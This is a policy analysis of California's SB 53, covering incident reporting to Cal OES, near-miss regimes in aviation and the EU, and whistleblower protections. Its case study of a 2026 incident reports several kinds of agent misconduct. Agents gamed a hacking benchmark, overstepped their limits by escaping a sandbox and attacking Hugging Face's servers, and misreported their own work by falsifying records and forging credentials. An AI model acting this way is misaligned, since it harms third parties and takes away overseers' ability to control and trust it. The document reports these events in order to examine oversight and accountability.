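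The Legislature exempted incident reports and summaries from the public records law because, it said, publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is reasonable while a vulnerability remains open, but the exemption has no end date, so a journalist can't use a records request to obtain the report even years after the developer has fixed the problem.

From January 2027, Cal OES must send an anonymized annual report to the Governor and the Legislature. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 covers so few companies that Cal OES may struggle to describe an incident in much detail without revealing whose it was. The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it may omit some that the public reported. If the first report contains no incidents,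 readers won't be able to tell whether nothing dangerous happened or dangerous events fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

### What Cal OES can do with a report

Before Cal OES passes a report to another part of government, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 doesn't say how soon the office must review a report or what the review should involve. The act gives the office no power to demand a developer's logs, interview its engineers or order it to stop using a model. The office can ask questions, and a developer may answer them to stay on good terms with the state.

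Cal OES is therefore confined to the base of the enforcement pyramid. It can try to persuade a developer, but another body has to threaten or penalize the developer. A report could support a later lawsuit if Cal OES decided to send it to the Attorney General.

The office has broad experience with emergencies but little with supervising AI companies. It coordinates California's response to disasters, runs the emergency telephone system and distributes grants. Under the law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the cybersecurity center that hosts the portal warns of cyberattacks, coordinates information about threats and assesses risks to critical infrastructure. Those skills would help with an AI agent that breaks into a computer network, but would be less useful for judging whether a model had deceived its developer or whether its advice had brought someone closer to making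 a pathogen.

The Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed $618,000 a year and two positions, out of 1,914 across Cal OES, to run both reporting mechanisms, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Assembly's floor analysis had earlier estimated that SB 53 could cost Cal OES "the low millions of dollars annually", depending on staffing.

Two people are probably enough to file a handful of reports, but they would struggle to investigate a complicated incident at a company with thousands of employees, especially if they had to cover cybersecurity, biology and machine learning between them. The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who joined after co-writing *Trust but Verify* at Oxford. But that report, published in November 2026, still lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California faces.

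### The federal alternative

Cal OES can also let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of California's. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that chooses this route declares its intention to Cal OES, and then complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify.

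This would spare companies from reporting the same event twice. It could also make a voluntary federal guideline binding in California on any company that opted into it. But the federal rules don't have to require reports to the state, so Cal OES might hear of an incident only if a federal agency chose to share it.

The option became more relevant in October 2026, when the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Whether any of these measures could qualify depends on the details. A federal process might be stricter than California's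 by covering more events, but weaker by being voluntary.

### Near misses in aviation

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, along with events that caused harm, though it notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. SB 53 excludes nearly all near misses, while aviation has collected reports of them for half a century.

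The United States created its Aviation Safety Reporting System after a crash that a warning about an earlier near miss might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning on to TWA's pilots.

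The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares what they wrote.

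People who file these reports also get some protection from punishment. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which fall outside the programme. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

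In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year, and more than two million since the programme began. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't measure how often a given mistake occurs, but the reports let analysts notice, for example, that many crews are misreading the same chart.

The comparison with AI has limits. Removing a name from a report usually hides the reporter in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, but it would hide an AI developer less well because only a few companies train frontier models. The aviation system also gives up some power to punish in return for information, which makes it harder for a regulator to escalate. The United States can do this because it doesn't rely on voluntary reports alone. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious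 incidents, and the FAA has its own inspectors. SB 53 provides no inspectors, so California would be giving up more if it promised not to use developers' reports against them.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also requires some developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines more broadly than California does. Its definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty applies to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

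A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet this duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it must look for incidents in news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders clear ways to report problems. Their reports to the authorities must include the timeline, the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action, so developers have to investigate incidents as well as report them.

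| | California's SB 53 | EU rules and code | US Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Frontier developers; the public may | Developers of models with systemic risk | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, voluntarily |
| **What they report** | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception | Serious harm, disruption of infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights | Unsafe events, other than accidents and crimes |
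| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours in some emergencies | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None, but 10 days to avoid a penalty |
| **Follow-up** | Optional amendment | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | NASA may contact the reporter for details |
| **Recipient** | Cal OES or an emergency authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | NASA |

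The difference in scope has already mattered. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organization GovAI. But the EU's definition of a serious incident still depends on harm, so it too can exclude near misses. The brief also criticizes the EU for not requiring an independent investigation and not requiring developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

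### What the state loses by not counting near misses

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when that failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised, and that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

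Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. The failure is still worth knowing about, because a model that turns to a real system when its practice one is broken could do much more damage at a bank or a power company. Other developers with similar tests would want to check for the same behaviour.

Developers might not look for incidents until someone gives them a reason. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), developers quickly found previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other companies after OpenAI disclosed the similar Hugging Face attack. A duty to report near misses could have prompted that search earlier, but it could also discourage companies from looking if they had to report what they found.

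A reporting system based on injuries could miss most safety events in hospitals. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of the research article, cites studies in which 82 percent of safety events caused no injury and fewer than 1 percent caused a serious one. The proportions for AI are unknown and may be very different. But if harmless failures are much more common than harmful ones, tracking them would reveal a trend sooner.

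A regulator using the pyramid could also tell from a series of near-miss reports whether persuasion was working. An official could telephone the company after a model escaped from a test environment, ask what had changed, and take a harder line if another escape followed. Without those reports, the official may first hear from a developer after somebody has died, when it is too late for the gentler steps and the state has no record of whether the company ignored earlier warnings.

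Near-miss reporting has drawbacks. Two employees could not read close to 100,000 reports a year, and AI companies run so many tests that a loose definition might cause staff to miss a serious warning among trivial ones. Developers would also need to know whether a report could lead to a penalty, since fear of penalties kept pilots from reporting in 1975. These are good reasons to choose carefully which events to report, but they don't justify waiting until someone is injured. An agent leaving its test environment and entering another organization's computers is a fairly clear event, and a developer could report it on Cal OES's existing four-item form.

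## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of incident reporting

SB 53's reporting duty had been in force for just over six months when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

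### The attack

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI started a large run on July 7, 2026. Many of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8, some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages.

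*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents on this message board by July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had invited in the three investigators, who work for the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

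The agents got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service, then used exposed login credentials and further flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems. The attack was mostly an attempt to learn how OpenAI would score the test. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden codes, but they expected a scorer to read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's scorer did not do this, so the attack gained them nothing.

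OpenAI later reported that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after OpenAI's announcement, concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, and three of the four categories in that definition require actual harm.

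Unauthorized access to a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt, so the intrusion would not qualify on this ground even if the agents could have reached model weights.

A catastrophic risk counts as an incident if it materializes and causes harm. The attack involved two kinds of conduct the statute lists, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the harm was far below the statute's catastrophic threshold, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary loss as limited. The attack would fit this category only on the cautious reading, under which any harm from such a risk counts.

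In ordinary language, "loss of control" is the best description of what happened. Hundreds of agents left their sandbox and spent days attacking an uninvolved company, and OpenAI didn't connect them to the attack until a week after it ended. The law, however, covers a loss of control only if it causes a death or an injury.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena found some uncertainty about every condition for it, because outsiders didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and breaking out through a software flaw isn't necessarily deceptive. The evidence became stronger in August. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents forged administrator credentials for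 an internal system.

The falsified entries investigators found were only small tests of the technique. Whenever the agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to tamper with the record, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a human. OpenAI could argue that the agents were cheating on an exam, not subverting its controls or monitoring. The state could reply that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and that the company would need the same records to find out what its agents had done. The state's argument seems better, especially for the forged credentials, which let agents past OpenAI's access controls.

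The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. The law excludes only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, and Arnold and Llerena think that an attack on a real company arguably falls outside that design. Some summaries make the exception sound broader, such as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

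The most difficult condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, and they consider this attack far from causing mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI later seemed to take a more serious view, calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world in its August summary. One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But a warning shot can reveal an existing danger without increasing it, and it's unclear whether that would satisfy the statute.

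OpenAI could therefore have defended either reporting or not reporting. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law gets the order of investigation and reporting wrong. It may take an investigation to establish that a model deceived its developer, but reports are meant to bring such information to light. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on August 4, but the investigators did not publish their evidence of falsified records until August 26.

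### The August 10 hearing

Two California Assembly committees had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the news broke. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committees that the recent incidents had come to light through voluntary public disclosure, not a legal duty to report (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, later asked him whether the portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number, but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold".

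Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, so she may have doubted that the law applied to anyone. By then, the law did apply to OpenAI, which had published its framework under it in May.

Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Snow mentioned deception, the one category that might have applied. She listed the thresholds as she understood them, including injury or death to 50 people and $1 billion in damage, and he did not correct her. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left deception out of its description of reportable incidents. Cal OES may have considered deception in private, but Snow gave the committees no reasoning for his conclusion, and they did not ask about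 that category.

Six days after August 4, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said he could not yet classify the incident legally and offered to follow up once the company finished investigating. Lindsay works on security and told the committees that he was not a policy expert, so OpenAI may have reached a conclusion that he wasn't in a position to share.

Cal OES was also still preparing for its role seven months after the law took effect. Snow said that its cybersecurity center had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the incidents, and that it was establishing procedures for responding to reports.

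A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable for ordinary breaches, since a law on catastrophic AI risk doesn't need to cover the theft of a developer's payroll records. But it is a poor answer in this case, because OpenAI's models were the attackers and the law names autonomous cyberattacks among the dangers it addresses. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026).

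### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion while it was happening, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its monitoring system uses language models to sort through security data, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so it had to switch to an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

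Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement. It could hardly have completed Cal OES's public form, because on July 16 it still didn't know which model had attacked it or whether a frontier developer was involved.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network, where agents had continued to break into systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of these credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect them to the attack.

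OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day. It outlined the escape and the attack but did not mention that staff had seen warning signs since May. Three days later, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and others called for far more detail, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI revealed the message board at a security conference on August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and released the technical report on August 26. In the report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

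These disclosures contained much more than SB 53 would have required. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that OpenAI's promised report would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under the law. But OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and the public waited five weeks for a full account of the early warnings.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation on July 29. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Cal OES has no power to demand such an investigation, or the access and records it relied on.

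OpenAI also set limits. Wijk and colleagues were to cover June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of their data came from July 7 or later. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, as well as the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models were involved?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did they do, and in what order?
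- How did they reason?
- Did they conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether the company had investigated and fixed the problem properly. The investigators also didn't examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

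OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the terms of the engagement. The investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted in the text. One of these concerned how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could not run that model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

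The report is good evidence of what the agents did, partly because it is so open about these weaknesses, but it contains much less about how the company behaved. An official deciding whether to escalate would want to know what managers knew before the attack and whether their fixes would keep working. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's organizational failures. OpenAI's own technical report provides some of this information, but METR and Redwood did not check its claims.

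### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organizations, and disclosed them on July 30. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that Claude had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside company running the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake, while Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access. The organizations had names very similar to those used as examples in the test.

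Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant this in the legal sense, SB 53 would not have required a report about that model's actions even if they had injured someone.

Snow told the same hearing that Meta's systems had also gained unauthorized access to real businesses. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local also noted that SB 53 did not cover any of these events. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) included Google among the companies involved in such incidents. OpenAI had by then paused training of its latest models while it reviewed incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites.

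In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the other companies' silence did not mean they had no failures. Later disclosures support this. METR has counted 44 cases at the big AI companies in which agents defied their users, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR's own investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

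### What a broader duty might have changed

OpenAI has acknowledged that there were several warnings before it connected its agents to Hugging Face. The table shows when a report would have been due if SB 53's 15-day deadline had also covered escapes and near misses.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July 5 incident were still unaware of the message board | Around June 10 |
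| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | July 12 |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 | July 20 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day | August 3 |

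Only the first report would have been due before the attack. The second would have been due while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, and the third a week after they had left. A broader definition would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had recognized the events in May as reportable. OpenAI says it did not yet understand their wider implications, but a clear rule about agents reaching the internet without permission might have made staff pass the information on.

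If Cal OES had received a report in June, it could have started pressing OpenAI for changes a month before the attack. It couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop, so the outcome would have depended on how the company responded to persuasion, or on whether the office involved the Attorney General. Instead, the state investigated and sued after OpenAI had made the attack public.

OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that developers will disclose serious incidents without being forced to. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. The German case suggests that developers may not disclose an incident when nobody has identified the attacker, though it isn't clear why OpenAI hadn't disclosed that one. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, and a small business or a water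 district might not have noticed the agents.

The case can't show how well the channel handles the incidents that SB 53 does cover. If a model had killed someone, the developer might have reported it promptly and Cal OES might have responded well. The case also doesn't show how many reports of other incidents the office has received.

OpenAI employees were another possible source of information for the state. Some saw the message board in May, and others traced the June 27 alert to the hacking test. Either group could have warned the authorities before the attack on Hugging Face if they had understood what they were seeing and felt safe reporting it.

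## What SB 53 protects when an employee reports

In May 2026, staff at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI had fired an employee for reporting this to the state, the employee might have had a strong claim against the company or none at all, depending on whether they had good reason to suspect a violation of law. If they didn't, the claim would have depended on whether their job involved managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

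### The two tiers

Before SB 53, California already had a whistleblower law that applied to every industry. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation and those whom the employer suspects of reporting one. SB 53 left this law in place and added section 1107.1, which protects covered employees of frontier developers who report some dangers even when no law has been broken.

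Before SB 53 passed, LawAI pointed out that another law protecting AI employees who report violations would probably be redundant. The trade groups that opposed the bill agreed that existing law was enough, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis. But a law that protects people who report violations is of little use when there are few rules to violate, and California had few on how developers should manage catastrophic risk.

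SB 53 created several legal duties whose violation employees can report. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, so skipping a step it promised there breaks a state statute. Any of its employees can report that under section 1102.5, whether they work in safety, sales or accounts. They can also report that the company hid a critical safety incident, failed to publish a transparency report, or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that employees now have legal protection, for the first time, when they correct what a company says about its safety framework, but only if they do so by telling the authorities.

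A covered employee who uses section 1107.1 to report a danger that breaks no law must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is putting the public in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The section is broader than the rest of SB 53 in that it applies to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from a small model that the incident reporting rules don't cover.

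| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can report** | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| **What they can report** | A suspected violation of any law, including SB 53 | A suspected violation of SB 53, or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| **Recipients outside the company** | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding a hearing or inquiry | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
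| **Recipients inside the company** | A superior, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
| **Civil penalty for retaliation** | Up to $10,000, paid to the employee | None of its own |

### A safety researcher and a skipped test

Suppose a large developer's framework promises an outside assessment before staff use a new model widely. A researcher on the safety team finds that hundreds of colleagues are using a model that nobody outside the company has assessed. Her job is to assess risk, so she is almost certainly a covered employee, and both sections protect her.

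The employee doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, because the broken promise is itself a violation. She also keeps her protection if she is wrong, as long as her mistake was reasonable. For example, an outside firm might have assessed the model under a code name she didn't know.

The employee's position is weaker if the company promises only "appropriate" assessment in its framework, since it can say it considered an internal review appropriate. Her position is weaker still if the company made the promise only in its voluntary safety policy, because she would then have to argue that the company had misled the public or that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

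The section an employee relies on could also affect what evidence she can safely hand over. Section 1102.5 doesn't apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer might say that its test logs are trade secrets. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, but it covers outside reports only to the Attorney General or a federal authority, so she would be safer giving the logs to the Attorney General than to Cal OES.

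### An engineer outside the safety team

An engineer who maintains the company's internal software notices that agents could use a shared service to pass messages and perhaps reach the internet. The company's framework contains no commitment about this service. Nobody has been hurt, the company has not lied to anyone, and the engineer's managers have told him they will look at it next quarter.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who has a danger to report but no violation. Section 1107.1 would protect him only if he is a "covered employee" and has reasonable cause to believe that the danger could lead to a catastrophe. On a narrow reading of "covered employee", he would be protected if he reported an ordinary breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, but not if he warned about a danger he considers much worse.

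He can still look for a violation, and may find one, because every framework must describe how the developer manages the risks of using its models internally. He could also argue that he is responsible for addressing the risk of unauthorized access to model weights, which might make him a covered employee. Or he could tell someone on the safety team, who could form their own view and report it. This is probably the most practical option, but it depends on a colleague taking a risk on his behalf, and section 1107.1 doesn't protect him for that conversation if he isn't covered himself.

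Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. The difficulty for a California employee would have been connecting a weakness in a test environment to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage before anyone knew what the agents would do.

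### A contracted red-teamer

Developers often pay outsiders to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. These testers may discover a danger before any employee does, but SB 53 has no provision protecting them. LawAI finds that companies providing evaluations are also unprotected from retaliation if they report a problem or assist a government investigation.

An individual tester's protection depends on who employs her. A self-employed red-teamer has the least, although LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer for a long time might persuade a court that she is really an employee. If a staffing agency employs her and supplies her to the developer, section 1102.5 may protect her from both companies, because its definition of an employer includes a "client employer", roughly a business that gets its workers from a labour contractor. Greenberg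 Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, cites California's broad rules on joint employers as a reason for developers to check their contractors' practices too.

If the person reporting works for an independent testing company, section 1102.5 forbids her employer from punishing her for reporting the developer's violation. But the developer could stop hiring the testing company, and her employer will know this when she asks whether to report. None of these arrangements protects her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

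### Where a report can go

Under section 1102.5, an employee who suspects a violation can report it to any government agency, including Cal OES. A covered employee worried about a danger that breaks no law has fewer choices, which don't include Cal OES. One choice is a "federal authority", but SB 53 doesn't define the term, and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress.

Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to the appropriate authority. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for not requiring these outside channels to keep an employee's identity confidential. The law does exempt covered employees' reports from public records requests, and the Attorney General's annual summary must not compromise their confidentiality. The exemption doesn't mention reports from other employees, so the engineer in the example above would have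 to rely on any other exemptions that apply.

Neither section protects an employee who goes to the press or a watchdog. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The nearest alternative is to testify before a public body. Section 1102.5 would have protected an OpenAI employee who told the Assembly committees about a suspected violation at their August hearing, and journalists could have reported the testimony.

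There are good reasons to send sensitive information to officials first, since a newspaper article about an unfixed weakness might help someone exploit it. But the restriction also excludes watchdogs. Under tripartism, a public interest group would see everything the regulator sees, whereas SB 53 doesn't let it see an employee's report to the state, and neither section protects the employee for giving it a copy.

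### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, the company must tell whoever made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

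The internal reporting channel could be useful even if the company does nothing. An employee who receives three monthly updates with no progress has a good reason to go to the Attorney General, and directors who have seen the report will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told. The company may also fix problems reported this way faster than any official could have. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes SB 53 overall but credits it for protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

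The standard for using the channel is lower than the standard for protection from retaliation. An employee can use the channel in "good faith", so an honest suspicion is enough. To win a retaliation case under section 1107.1, the employee must have had "reasonable cause to believe" that there was a danger or a violation, which also requires some objective basis for the suspicion. LawAI points out that this leaves a gap between the two standards. For example, a researcher might honestly but groundlessly suspect that a model is hiding its abilities, and report this through the channel. If the company works out who sent the report and demotes him, he has no claim under that section, even though he used the channel properly.

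LawAI thinks companies will often be able to work out who made a report, especially if only a small safety team has access to the channel. SB 53 doesn't forbid them from trying. It also doesn't specify who runs the channel. Employees may hesitate to use one managed by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive whose decisions they want to question. All employees probably have legal protection if they use the channel to report a violation, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require companies to give all of them access.

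### If the company retaliates

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, the employee must first show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the developer's action against them, though it need not have been the main one. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

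The difference matters because employers rarely write down that they fired someone for whistleblowing. For example, the safety researcher might lose her job three weeks after her report, and the company might blame a reorganization. If she shows that her manager complained about the report before choosing whom to dismiss, the company must prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed her even without the report, and showing that the reorganization was real is not enough. LawAI says that the same shift in the burden of proof applies to employees who report violations under section 1102.5.

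The court can also temporarily order the company to stop retaliating before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding, it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force while the company appeals, but it doesn't stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated.

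An employee who wins may recover damages, according to Greenberg Traurig, and the court may order the company to pay their legal fees. That makes it easier to find a lawyer, but the employee won't know whether they will be paid until the case ends.

Under section 1102.5, an employer that retaliates can owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its framework or fails to report an incident, but not when it retaliates. The $10,000 penalty may not be available in every case either, since the wording ties it to violations of section 1102.5, which doesn't cover reports of lawful dangers.

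LawAI calls the fine too small to deter a large frontier developer, but says lawsuits still could. Damages for well-paid staff might far exceed $10,000. But relying on lawsuits leaves enforcement to the employee, who may then have no income and would face a company with plenty of lawyers.

### Is the protection an illusion?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, is the harshest critique of these provisions. Early drafts of the bill also protected contractors, board members and company officers. Legislators removed those groups in the first week of September 2025, shortly before the final vote, and limited section 1107.1 to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. The Governor's working group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Senator Scott Wiener,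 the bill's author, said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments.

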